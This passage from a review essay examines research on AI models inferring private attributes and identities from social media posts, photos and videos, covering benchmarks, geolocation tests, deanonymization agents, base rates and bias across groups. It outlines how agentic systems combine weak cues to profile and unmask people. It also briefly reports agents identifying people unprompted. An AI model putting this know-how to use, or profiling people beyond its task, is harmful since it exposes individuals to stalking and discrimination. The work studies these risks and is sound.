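Staab et al. and Tömekçe et al. kept their Reddit data private to protect the people in it, so others cannot rerun the tests on the same data. Researchers can safely publish a benchmark of invented users, and they know every right answer because they wrote the profiles first.

The clues in PRISM were generated from the same attributes that models had to infer. One program wrote a profile, another wrote life events to fit it, and others turned the events into posts, captions and finally images. Real users post jokes, old photos and pictures of their friends, and some of them lie. A model that infers a woman's age from a generated photo never has to work out whether she is the user or the user's sister.

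The models that write the clues may also have the same tendencies as the models being tested. Li and colleagues used Qwen and Doubao to help create the users, then tested both models, and used a version of Qwen as one of the judges. If a generator tends to make nurses female and engineers male, a model with the same tendency will be more accurate on these users than on real nurses and engineers. The designers also decide how many clues to plant, so the results cannot show how much real people reveal. The same is true of the 50 fictional accounts of Peng and colleagues, whose weak clues build up across posts.

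But synthetic tests are not always easier. Khan and colleagues scored 88.7% on SynthPAI, a set of invented users with Reddit-style comments, using the direct method that reached 92% on real Reddit users. The figures are hard to compare because the synthetic test covered eight attributes and the real one only age and sex.

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a different ability, linking scattered evidence to one person. The researchers invented 40 people, each with ten images and a written description, and connected the material through names, faces, addresses and similar details. The models had to judge whether two images concerned the same person, for example, or follow a chain from a face to a place to a name. They tested more than 50 models in English and Chinese.

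| Model | Score, refusals counted as failures | Score on questions answered | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.92 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 45% |

Reporting both scores avoids the confusion in PRISM. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time when it answered, although the first score might suggest that it was bad at linking evidence. Some of that lead could come from refusing the harder questions. GPT-5 refused about 30% of questions at the lowest reasoning setting and 68% at the highest.

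Refusals by commercial models offer limited protection, because a stranger can use another model. Anyone can download the smallest Qwen3-VL model in the test, which scored 0.87, the same as a version eight times its size. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models in the table. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that real evidence is noisier and less complete than their 40 tidy files, so these scores probably overstate how well the models would link evidence about real people.

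### Real videos and "unknown" answers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had already published. They asked several models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and versions of Qwen, to infer seven attributes of the person who made each video. Most of these models now have successors. Sixty people, with an average age of 23, judged ten videos each. Both models and people could answer "unknown", but people almost never did, except for location.

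Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a "super-human" ability to infer private attributes. Their main example is occupation, where GPT-4o mini was right 77% of the time when it gave an answer, compared with 30% for the human judges. But the model answered "unknown" in 96.5% of cases, so it named the right occupation in fewer than 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an answer for 43% of the videos and was right on 68% of those, or about 29% of all the videos, which is practically the same as the human judges.

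A model that names few occupations but is usually right may be more dangerous than a person who guesses every time, because its answers are useful to someone looking for a few easy targets among thousands of accounts. But these results do not show that models can infer more about a given person than a human viewer can.

The study also casts doubt on models' explanations. The researchers asked models which objects in a video had led to each inference, then hid those objects and repeated the test. Hiding the cited objects tended to affect the results for gender, but the link was weak for other attributes. Models often cited mobile phones, although phones made their answers less accurate. A model may therefore give a convincing explanation about a socket or a holiday when its answer depends on something else.

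### Whether models hold back a location

Even an accurate model could protect people by declining to answer when they would not want a stranger to have the information. Yang, Mendes and colleagues tested whether models do this in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (2026). Contextual integrity is the idea that information should be shared only in ways that fit the setting it came from. The researchers collected 1,200 real photos, many showing bystanders, children or events such as protests. Human annotators decided whether a model should give each photo's exact location, only the city or country, or nothing.

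The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. When asked only where a photo was taken, OpenAI's o3 did best, giving the level of detail the annotators wanted 49.7% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. GPT-5 gave too much detail for 47.6% of the photos and too little for 7.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave too much for 11.5% and too little for 39.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 protected people in sensitive photos better, but was less helpful with photos that nobody would mind a stranger locating.

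Asking in steps, first for the country and then for the city, made o3 more likely to reveal where a photo was taken. Among photos that did not seem intended to share a location, it named an exact place for 35% when asked a single question and 97% when asked a series of questions. Claude Sonnet 4's rate barely changed, from 5% to 7%.

These figures measure how detailed a model's answers were, not whether they were correct. When asked a single question, GPT-5 placed 28.7% of the photos within a kilometre of their true location. Many of the other exact answers would have sent a stalker to the wrong address, which could harm the people living there but would not expose the person in the photo. The photos came from public collections, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would make the models look more accurate than they would be on new photos.

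Newer models may locate photos more precisely. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 40.2% of their test photos within half a kilometre of the correct location. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash placed 23.9% within a kilometre when asked a single question. Differences in the photos or questions may explain part of the gap. Google has since released a successor to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

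## Inference from many posts taken together

The location tests gave a model one photo at a time. An account usually holds dozens or hundreds of posts, and a cue too weak to support a conclusion on its own can still contribute to one when combined with others.

### How weak cues multiply

Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplying the initial odds of a hypothesis by one factor for each cue. Each factor is how many times more likely the cue is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

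Suppose a hypothesis is true of one person in a thousand, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. Suppose also that an account contains five cues, each six times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and that the cues are independent in the same sense as the ten invented Likes in the earlier example. The five factors multiply to 6⁵, or 7,776, so the odds become 7,776 to 999, a probability of about 0.89.

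| Independent cues | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the hypothesis is true | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3.5% | 18% | 56% | 89% |

After three cues the hypothesis is still probably false. The fourth and fifth cues are no stronger than the first, but they raise the probability more because the odds are by then close to even, where a factor of six changes the probability most. One cue that is six times more likely if the hypothesis is false lowers the probability from 89% to 56%, so anyone who collects only supporting cues will be too confident.

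Largely unrelated facts come close to this ideal. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026), Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues cite the well-known finding that postal code, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans. A postal area might have roughly 8,000 residents, while 80 years of birthdays and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations. If the residents were spread evenly over those combinations, each would have about an 87% chance of being the only one with their combination.

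Tsaprazlis and colleagues applied the idea to details within a single photo, such as a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device. They tested eight vision-language models on 6,736 images. The leading models could distinguish serious from trivial exposure, especially with guidance, but underestimated the risk when it came only from the combined details.

### What overlap takes away

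Cues from one person's account are rarely independent. If the fifth cue only repeats the fourth, as a second photo of the same building might, the probability stays at 56%. If three of the five are repeats, two cues remain and the probability is 3.5%.

Partial overlap is more common and harder to spot. Suppose the hypothesis is that Ruth, the invented user with the lanyard, is a nurse at a particular hospital. One person in a thousand is. Five of her posts suggest that she is often at that hospital. All the nurses are often there, but so is one in fifty of everyone else, including contractors, patients and people visiting relatives. Each cue alone may still be six times as common among the nurses. But the other people who are often at the hospital tend to show several of the cues, while everyone else seldom shows any. All five together are therefore only about 50 times as common among the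 nurses, and the probability that Ruth is one of them is about 5%. Treating the cues as independent would give 89%.

Ten more posts of the same kind would not make it more likely that Ruth is a nurse, since they would only confirm that she is often at the hospital. A photo of her in a nurse's uniform would, because it distinguishes nurses from visitors.

*ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on probability estimates by language models, proves that cues with a common hidden cause occur together more often than the product of their separate probabilities.

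### A benchmark of scattered clues

SopriBench (June 2026), a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, contains 50 fictional accounts designed around evidence spread across several posts. The designers chose to make 63% of the exposed attributes cross-post.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated a hidden profile of 28 attributes for each user and wrote ten ordinary posts that included clues to those attributes as incidental details. Seven annotators corrected the generated images. When 104 people tried to distinguish the benchmark's photos from real ones, they were right 61% of the time, so the images are fairly convincing. The labels are less consistent, since the share of attributes that need evidence from two or more posts is 63% by one count but only 51% by the benchmark's separate difficulty grades.

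To grade a system's answers, Peng and colleagues use an exposure score that depends on how specific and how sensitive each correct answer is:

exposure score = Σ(g × s) / Σs

Here g runs from 0 for a wrong or missing answer to 1 for a fully specific one, and s is the attribute's sensitivity, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous to reveal). The sums cover every attribute that the posts expose.

Suppose a user's posts expose a home address and a health condition, both with sensitivity 4, and exercise habits, with sensitivity 2. A system gets half credit for the address because it names only the right city, full credit for the exercise habits and none for the health condition. Its score is (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 4) / 10, or 0.40. A simple count would give it two attributes out of three.

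The score does not penalize false claims about attributes the posts do not expose, and a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. The score therefore measures how much of the planted information a system recovers, but not how much of the resulting profile is true.

### What the four approaches recovered

| System | Attributes matched | Exposure score | Exposure score, cross-post attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
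| Language model, all text at once | 34% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Vision-language model, text and images post by post | 49% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| One agent with search tools | 63% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Argus, which keeps and checks hypotheses | 71% | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Adding pictures raised the score by half. Adding search tools raised it by the same amount again, because a system can learn little from a name on a sign if it can't look the name up. Argus, the researchers' own system, had the same tools as the single agent, but it keeps a list of open hypotheses with the evidence for each, returns to them when new evidence appears, and accepts a conclusion only after checking that the evidence supports it.

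For one fictional user, a photo showed a sign with the name of a housing complex, but complexes in several cities had that name, so Argus did not yet assign a city. A later photo contained a district name, which identified the city, and a notice about property-management fees, which suggested that the user lived there and was not visiting. The notice added information that another photo of the building would not have. The single agent detected both the sign and the notice but did not connect them.

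Argus led the single agent by 0.11 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.15). Its overall score of 0.55 does not quite fit its scores on the four types of evidence, which were all at least 0.56. An average cannot be lower than its lowest part, so either the overall score was calculated differently or one of the figures is slightly off. The exact size of the lead on cross-post attributes is therefore uncertain, though the order of the systems is not in doubt.

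Without the checking step, Argus matched about 23 more of the 781 attributes (74% instead of 71%), but its exposure score fell from 0.55 to 0.50. An attribute counts as matched if the answer is right at any level of detail, so naming the right province is enough. Argus made plausible guesses that it would have left open with the check in place. This added matches, but the average match earned about 77% of the full marks for specificity, compared with about 85% with the check. The answers also tended to concern less sensitive matters. The score does not penalize false claims, so it probably understates the value of checking to someone who needs a correct profile.

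OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded all the answers and also did most of the reasoning inside Argus. Peng and colleagues had people review 546 of its grading decisions, and the reviewers agreed with 94% of the matches and 91% of the specificity scores, so serious bias towards Argus is unlikely. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the fictional users and handled difficult images for Argus. This overlap may have helped Argus, just as PRISM may have favoured the models that helped to create it.

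### Ten photos from a private album

In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 251 volunteers in 31 occupations to each choose ten photos from their own collections and report 12 attributes about themselves, including age, income, health, occupation and personality type. Their system, HolmesEye, analyzes the photos singly and in groups of three, then generates follow-up questions about information that is still missing.

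With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HolmesEye averaged 90.5 out of 100, compared with 79.7 for the same model given a single prompt. Fifty educated people, who could use search engines, averaged 75.5 on a sample of the albums. They took about eleven and a half minutes per album, while HolmesEye took under three and a half.

With the single prompt, Claude's average on 50 of the albums rose from 62 with five photos to 80 with ten, then barely changed with an eleventh. This pattern is consistent with photos containing overlapping cues, though part of the early gain came from answers that were missing when there were few photos.

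The 90.5 is not a percentage of correct answers. Seven of the attributes were graded by how close the estimate came, so a system that always answered "average" would also earn marks. Claude itself graded four others on a five-step scale of similarity. HolmesEye scored 70 on one of these, the Myers-Briggs type, which is a code of four letters with two options each. Random guessing would score 50 if the grader gave a quarter of the marks for each correct letter.

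The volunteers also picked photos that hinted at their attributes, as the researchers had asked, whereas people don't choose photos this way for an ordinary album. Some volunteers replaced their own photos with similar public images. On SopriBench, where the clues are more scattered, HolmesEye had an exposure score of 0.38, lower than the score of the single agent with search tools.

### Profiles from hundreds of comments

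Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, studied much longer records, from 250 very active Reddit users who wrote an average of 857 posts and comments each over five months. Their system, AutoProfiler, reads each account in small batches and merges what it finds into a running profile, resolving contradictions as it goes.

AutoProfiler, running on GPT-4, listed an average of 86 attributes per user. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of its claims and agreed with every one that it had rated high-confidence, about 98% of the total. As with the labels of Staab and colleagues, this agreement shows only that the claims fitted the comments, not that they were true. The average of 86 includes both facts that users had stated and facts that AutoProfiler inferred.

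Du and colleagues studied how exposure grows with activity by taking five users from each of seven activity groups and counting the LinkedIn profiles that matched each user's inferred attributes.

| Comments per user | Under 300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | 500–600 | 600–700 | 700–800 | Over 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes inferred | 28 | 44 | 48 | 51 | 60 | 85 | 99 |
| LinkedIn profiles that fit | 88 | 73 | 61 | 42 | 32 | 21 | 10 |

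The individual figures are rough because each group had so few users, but the trend is steady. A short list is useful only if it includes the right person, and the users' real identities were unknown. Some may not have had a LinkedIn profile.

Du and colleagues tested inference on 220 Twitter accounts whose owners' attributes were known, 100 belonging to celebrities and 120 to academics and doctoral students who post under their own names. Of the attributes GPT-4 inferred, 86% to 90% were correct. From the resulting profiles, GPT-4 also guessed which celebrity an account belonged to 92% of the time, even though a tool had masked names and places in the tweets. But the researchers had told the model that the person was famous, and these were the 100 most-followed individuals on the platform, whereas an ordinary user has to be picked out from a far larger pool of candidates.

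Reading in batches seemed to help on SynthPAI, a set of 300 invented Reddit-style users. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler averaged 87% across eight attributes, compared with 78% for the direct method of Staab and colleagues. But Khan and colleagues got 89% from the direct method with GPT-4o, so some of the advantage may disappear with a better model.

### Linking two accounts

Cues can also show that two accounts belong to the same person. Linking accounts is not itself attribute inference, but a stranger who connects an anonymous account to one with a real name can attribute everything stated on either to a known person, without having to infer it.

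In the classic demonstration, researchers matched anonymous film ratings that Netflix had released for a competition to public profiles on IMDb. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a version of this with AI agents in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. When they had the least information per person, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for a conventional matching method. In a separate test, the agents sometimes identified people even when nobody had asked them to.

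*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, tested whether people can be identified from ordinary posts, which are less structured than ratings. The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. After a language model had removed names, links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent with web access identified 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time.

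In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 from Hacker News. With the threshold set so that 99% of matches were correct, their system found 45.1% of the matching accounts, compared with 0.1% for a method adapted from the Netflix work.

A study of film discussions on Reddit shows most directly how posts reveal more as they accumulate. Researchers split the comments of each of 9,781 users into two artificial accounts, one for the main film forum and one for smaller forums, and tested whether a system could match them. At a setting where 90% of its matches were correct, the system linked 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The overall rate was 8.5%, because nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both. Rare films are more useful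 for matching than popular ones, because thousands of people discuss the same blockbuster.

These rates are probably too high for people who take care to stay anonymous. Someone who links their LinkedIn profile has little to hide and may write less guardedly, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two accounts kept apart on purpose. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the share of matches that are correct should be similar for real accounts, because a cautious system should not make more wrong guesses there.

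That share also depends on how many of the accounts have a match to find. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could still link about 9% of those accounts while keeping 90% of its matches right. To do that, it would have to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the accounts that have no match. They tested only 5,000 such accounts, so even if the system made no mistakes on them, the true error rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000. At that rate, fewer than 2% of its matches would be right.

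## Errors, base rates and differences between groups

When few accounts have a true match, even a tiny error rate can make most of the reported matches wrong. The same applies to inferring any uncommon attribute.

### Rare attributes

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 users have a certain illness. A model flags 80% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It flags 400 of the 500 people with the illness, but also 1,900 of the 9,500 without it. Only 400 of the 2,300 flagged people, about 17%, have the illness.

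For a base rate b, the share of flags that are right is

(b × sensitivity) / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

The same model gives very different results in different populations:

| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 80% | 50% | 17% | 4% | 0.4% |

Its owner could honestly call it "80% accurate" in every column.

The 5% example is close to a real case. Kosinski and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.88 for men's sexual orientation, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% under the usual bell-curve assumptions. At their sample's base rate of 4.3%, only about 15% of the men such a model flagged as gay would be gay.

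A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms, but the model misses more ill people. If the model flagged only 1% of healthy users, it would find about 26% of the ill ones. Among the 10,000 users, it would flag 130 with the illness and 95 without it, so 58% of its flags would be right. It would miss the other 370 ill people.

Even when only 17% of flags are correct, they can be useful to someone who can check each one, because they cut the search from 10,000 people to 2,300 and keep four fifths of the targets. An organisation that acts on the flags without checking them acts on a wrong inference about almost five people for each one it identifies correctly.

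Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025), in *Text speaks louder*, showed how much an unbalanced population can inflate a model's accuracy. They trained a neural language model to predict the Myers-Briggs types of 8,600 members of a personality forum from their posts, one letter at a time. When they hid mentions of the types, the model's predictions of intuitive versus sensing types had the highest accuracy of any letter (86.2%) but the lowest AUC (0.565), because intuitive types far outnumbered sensing types on the forum.

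### Noise in the questionnaire

Counting errors requires a right answer to compare with, and for personality that answer is a questionnaire score with errors of its own. If the errors are random, they lower every correlation by a fixed proportion:

observed r = r with the true trait × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Its square root is the highest correlation any model can reach with those scores, which is 0.71 for openness in the Kosinski study.

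Short questionnaires have the lowest ceilings. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) studied spoken interviews, not social media posts, in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, but they measured the reliability of a ten-item questionnaire that many social media studies also use. It has two items per trait. Among their 518 American adults, reliability ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness, which puts the ceilings at about 0.66 and 0.83. The true ceilings may be somewhat higher, because Zhu and colleagues estimated reliability from how well the two items agree, and items that cover different sides of a trait can disagree even when their total is accurate.

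Defenders of personality prediction can therefore argue that the published figures are too low, and correct for noise in the questionnaire by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. With a reliability of 0.70, the average correlation of 0.38 that Park and colleagues obtained from Facebook posts would become 0.45. This is a legitimate estimate of how closely the predictions follow the trait itself, but the practical difference is small. The model would place about 65 people in 100 on the correct side of the median, instead of 62.

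The correction also assumes that the errors are random. If people who want to look good describe themselves too favorably in both the questionnaire and their posts, a model can learn to predict the flattering answers, and the correlation will be too high instead of too low. There is no reason to correct for noise in the predictions, because that noise affects anyone who uses them.

A very weak correlation stays weak after correction for noise. When Zhu and colleagues simply asked OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to rate the people in the transcripts, its best correlation with the questionnaire was 0.16, for conscientiousness, or 0.19 after correction. The correlations for openness and neuroticism were about zero, and would remain so after any correction.

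GPT-4.1 mini predicted the same questionnaire answers much better after training on 80% of the participants. In the better of two runs, its correlations for the remaining 20% were 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. The noise correction would raise the conscientiousness correlation to 0.86, which is hard to believe for a prediction from a few thousand words of speech.

The high correlation may arise because Zhu and colleagues pooled five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. If firefighters rated themselves as more conscientious than students did, a model could recognise firefighters from their stories and predict the firefighters' average for each of them. That would produce a high correlation even if the model could not tell one firefighter from another.

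Other results fit this suspicion. A simpler model reached a correlation of 0.58 for conscientiousness when it learned from only 82 people and 0.48 when it learned from 414, as might happen if the main cue were crude and easy to pick up. The results also depend heavily on details of the procedure. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, an earlier version of the work, reported only 0.07 for that trait with the same kind of model and the same text encoder. With about 104 people in the test group, chance can also change a correlation considerably.

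### When the text contains the answer

Members of the forum that Saeteros and colleagues studied often stated their personality types, whereas a firefighter who talks about his job doesn't state his personality score. The members had come to discuss Myers-Briggs theory, and wrote things like "we INFPs" in the posts from which the model had to infer whether they were INFPs. Researchers have used this collection of posts for years, often with higher accuracy than they get for the Big Five.

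To test how much the model relied on these statements, Saeteros and colleagues replaced every type name, only 1.6% of the words, with a placeholder and retrained the model. As a control, they also hid the same number of words at random.

| AUC | Original posts | Type names hidden | Random words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted or extraverted | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Intuitive or sensing | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
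| Feeling or thinking | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Judging or perceiving | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

For three of the four letters, hiding the type names removed more than half of the model's advantage over chance. Hiding random words made almost no difference, so the loss of text did not cause the drop. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* that the researchers said the models had in effect been "cheating".

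Even the lower figures probably overstate what the model inferred. The placeholder that replaced each type name was itself one of the strongest signs of an extravert. Members also used other jargon that the researchers had not hidden, such as "7w6", a type in a rival theory, the Enneagram.

Tests on Facebook posts or Reddit comments have the same flaw whenever researchers leave in the sentence that gives the attribute away.

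Saeteros and colleagues found a more modest but sounder result in 2,479 essays by college students, who wrote whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. The students also answered a Big Five questionnaire. The models correctly classified the writers as high or low on a trait 59% to 64% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. That corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.28 to 0.42, much the same as for Facebook posts. Many of the words that influenced the classifications made sense, such as "sorority" for extraversion. But "hate" counted towards agreeableness, apparently because of sentences such as one in which a student hates it when her parents have to pay for her.

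General-purpose models that had no training on these essays did worse. Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *PsyTEx*, asked GPT-4o and four open models to classify the writers, and the models' average accuracy was 52% to 57%. The researchers then had each model mark the passages it considered relevant to a trait, deleted those passages, and asked again. Accuracy stayed between 51% and 57%. Varying details such as the wording of the question changed 20% to 40% of the models' decisions, without consistently improving them.

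Bhandarkar and colleagues suggest that the models score people without much regard to the relevant content, but deleting the relevant passages clearly affected GPT-4o's answers. With the full essays, it identified 89% of the writers who were high in openness but only 20% of those who were low, because it called nearly everyone open. After the deletions, it identified 46% of the high scorers and 75% of the low scorers. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 60%, so in lens model terms, it had been using cues with little validity.

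### Predicting the impression instead of the person

Observers also rely on invalid cues, which makes their impressions easier to predict than the person's own answers. In *The Pictures we Like are our Image*, Segalin, Perina and colleagues compared the two for 300 members of the photo site Flickr. Each member answered the ten-item questionnaire about themselves. Twelve Italian judges who did not know the members answered it for each member after looking at 200 pictures that member had marked as favourites. The study averaged the judges' ratings.

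A program predicted this attributed personality from the colours, composition and texture of the pictures, with a correlation of up to 0.68. The best correlation for self-reports was 0.26. These correlations correspond to placing about 74 and 58 people in 100 on the correct side of the median. In their work on Facebook profile pictures, Segalin and colleagues describe a later neural network that members of the same group used on the same Flickr data. It was right 65% of the time for attributed traits and 54% for self-reports.

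One reason for the gap is that the judges had seen only the pictures. Everything they used to tell members apart was therefore in the material the program analysed, whereas the members' own answers drew on their whole lives.

The averaged ratings may also have been less noisy than the questionnaire. Individual judges agreed little, sharing only 8% of the variation in their ratings for openness and 28% for extraversion, but averaging cancels much of the disagreement. The usual formula for n judges who share a proportion a of the variation is

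reliability of the average = n × a / (1 + (n − 1) × a)

For twelve judges, this gives about 0.51 for openness and 0.82 for extraversion. The members' own scores came from the same short form, which had a reliability between 0.43 and 0.69 in the interview study.

The correlation of 0.68 is therefore a poor measure of how well the program predicted the members' actual personalities. Their self-reports correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.32 to 0.55, depending on the trait. If the program's predictions were related to the self-reports only through the judges' impressions, they would correlate with the self-reports at between 0.22 (0.68 × 0.32) and 0.37 (0.68 × 0.55). Predicting impressions is still useful for some purposes, since strangers treat people according to the impression they make, but it is misleading to present the predictions as a person's character.

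In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, also using observers' ratings, in this case from crowdworkers, as the right answers. They gave 27 vision-language models 1,104 videos, each showing one person talking for 15 seconds. The models had to place the person on one of five levels for each Big Five trait. They also had to answer multiple-choice questions about what happened in the video, such as when an expression changed or what the person was doing with a hand at a given second.

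Kang and colleagues counted a video as correctly rated if the model got at least three of the five traits exactly right. On average, 51% of these correct ratings came from models that had failed most of the questions about the same video. The researchers call this the "Prejudice Gap" because they consider a rating without evidence a prejudice.

The share was 88% for GPT-4o mini but averaged 14.5% for the three best models overall, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google and OpenAI have since replaced. The problem is therefore much less common in recent commercial models than the average across all models.

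The questions are also an imperfect test of what a rating is based on. The models averaged 65% on questions about cause and effect, but only 31% on questions about what was happening in a small area of the picture at a particular moment. A person could form a fair impression of someone and still fail the second kind. Conversely, a model that answers correctly may still have based its rating on the speaker's age or smile. The test shows that many models lack the detailed evidence that would justify their ratings, but it doesn't show that they guess from stereotypes.

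### Other groups, platforms and periods

A cue that is valid for one group can be worthless for another, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show the difference. In the clearest measurement of this, a study of depression, Rai and colleagues recruited 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half white, matched by age and sex. The participants answered a standard depression questionnaire and shared their status updates.

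Among white participants, those with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more overall, but their use did not vary with depression. Several topics of negative emotion, such as self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, were also associated with depression only among white participants.

To see whether the models simply lacked examples from Black users, Rai and colleagues trained one model on each group, with similar amounts of text, and tested both models on both groups.

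| Correlation with depression score | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on white users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on Black users' posts did not improve predictions for Black users. A correlation of 0.13 puts about 54 people in 100 on the correct side of the median, compared with 63 for a correlation of 0.39. Noise in the questionnaire is unlikely to explain this gap, because by the formula above the questionnaire would have to be about a ninth as reliable among Black participants as among white participants.

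The cause is unclear. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in the language of Black users, or may show in words or other features they did not examine. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that Facebook is public and that people who expect prejudice may keep their distress for private conversations, so the result may have more to do with Facebook than with language. Guntuku, one of the researchers behind the study, told Penn LDI, a health economics institute, that differences in how people use social media or disclose things there could be responsible.

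The figures in the table come from counts of words, phrases and topics. These counts did slightly better than the older neural model for both groups, so that model did not limit the results. De Freitas also argues that newer language models, trained on far more varied text, might detect what the older one missed, which is possible.

Whatever the cause, a screening program that works moderately well for white users would be nearly useless for Black users, and someone who looked only at its overall accuracy would not notice. Accuracy does not always differ between groups, though, and GPT-4 ranked men by personality about as well as it ranked women.

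Accuracy can also drop when a model is used on another platform. The Facebook-trained language model's predictions correlated only about half as strongly with questionnaire scores for Twitter users, though the shorter length of tweets may partly explain this. Paxton-Fear, Hodges and Buckley (2018), in *A picture tells a thousand words*, compared people's profile pictures on Facebook and Twitter and found that the links with personality differed between the two sites and were not always in the expected direction. Some signals do carry over, as they did from Twitter to Flickr in Samani and colleagues' work.

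Evidence on how well models hold up over time is mostly indirect, because researchers rarely train a model on one period and test it unchanged on new people years later. The income study came closest to doing this, and Likes may have done worse than words in it partly because the patterns of Likes were outdated. Some cues are obviously specific to the people studied. In the student essays, "Emily" was among the words most associated with agreeableness, and "squirrel" was among those most associated with low conscientiousness. A model that relies on such words is using associations found among the students who wrote those essays between 1997 and 2004, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for anyone else.

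### One person and the average of many

Random errors matter most when someone uses a prediction to judge one person. If an employer uses a model with r = 0.38 to predict applicants' extraversion, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best estimate for an applicant whose prediction is one standard deviation above the average prediction is about 54. The typical error is 10 × √(1 − 0.38²), or 9.3 points, only slightly less than the 10 points from assuming that everyone is average. There is a 95% chance that the applicant's true score is between about 36 and 72, which excludes only the lowest 8% of the population and the highest 1% or so, so an employer who rejects the applicant as too extraverted is close to choosing at random.

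Random errors largely cancel when predictions are averaged over many people, so the same model becomes useful for groups. Suppose the residents of two cities differ in average neuroticism by a fifth of a standard deviation. With questionnaire scores, researchers would need about 200 people in each city for the difference to be twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation). With predictions, they would need 1/r² times as many, provided that differences between cities show up in posts the same way as differences between individuals. For r = 0.38, that is about seven times as many, or 1,400 per city, a sample that is easy to collect from social media but expensive to survey. An advertiser who wants a somewhat more extraverted audience than average benefits in the same way, since it doesn't matter which members of the audience the model got wrong.

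Averaging doesn't cancel errors that go in the same direction for a whole group. Suppose researchers used the depression model trained on white users to compare a mostly white neighbourhood with a mostly Black one. Black participants used "I" more often whether or not they were depressed, so a model that treats the word as a sign of depression would tend to rate the Black neighbourhood as more depressed than it is. Including more residents would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this error.

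## Inference by platforms and companies, and what users expect

A model that misjudges a whole group does the most harm when a company runs it on everyone. Platforms can do this, and they can also use material outside researchers never see, such as photos a user selects but decides not to post. Platforms publish little about what their models infer or how often they are right, so much of the evidence comes from regulators and from researchers who reverse-engineered the apps.

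### Image models on the phone

Social media apps now run some of their models on the user's phone instead of company servers, which lets outsiders examine them. In *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) modified Android phones to record which functions TikTok and Instagram called, trace those that returned probabilities, and feed in their own test images.

TikTok's model ran whenever the app's camera was open, even if the user had not chosen a filter. For each face, it estimated an age and a value called "boy_prob", apparently the probability that the face was male. The app saved the results in an encrypted file on the phone. Instagram's model ran when a user picked a photo for a Reel (a short video), before the user uploaded anything. It scored the photo from 0 to 1 on each of 512 concepts, including "child", "beard", "nudity" and "great wall of china", and the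 app kept the ten highest scores for further processing.

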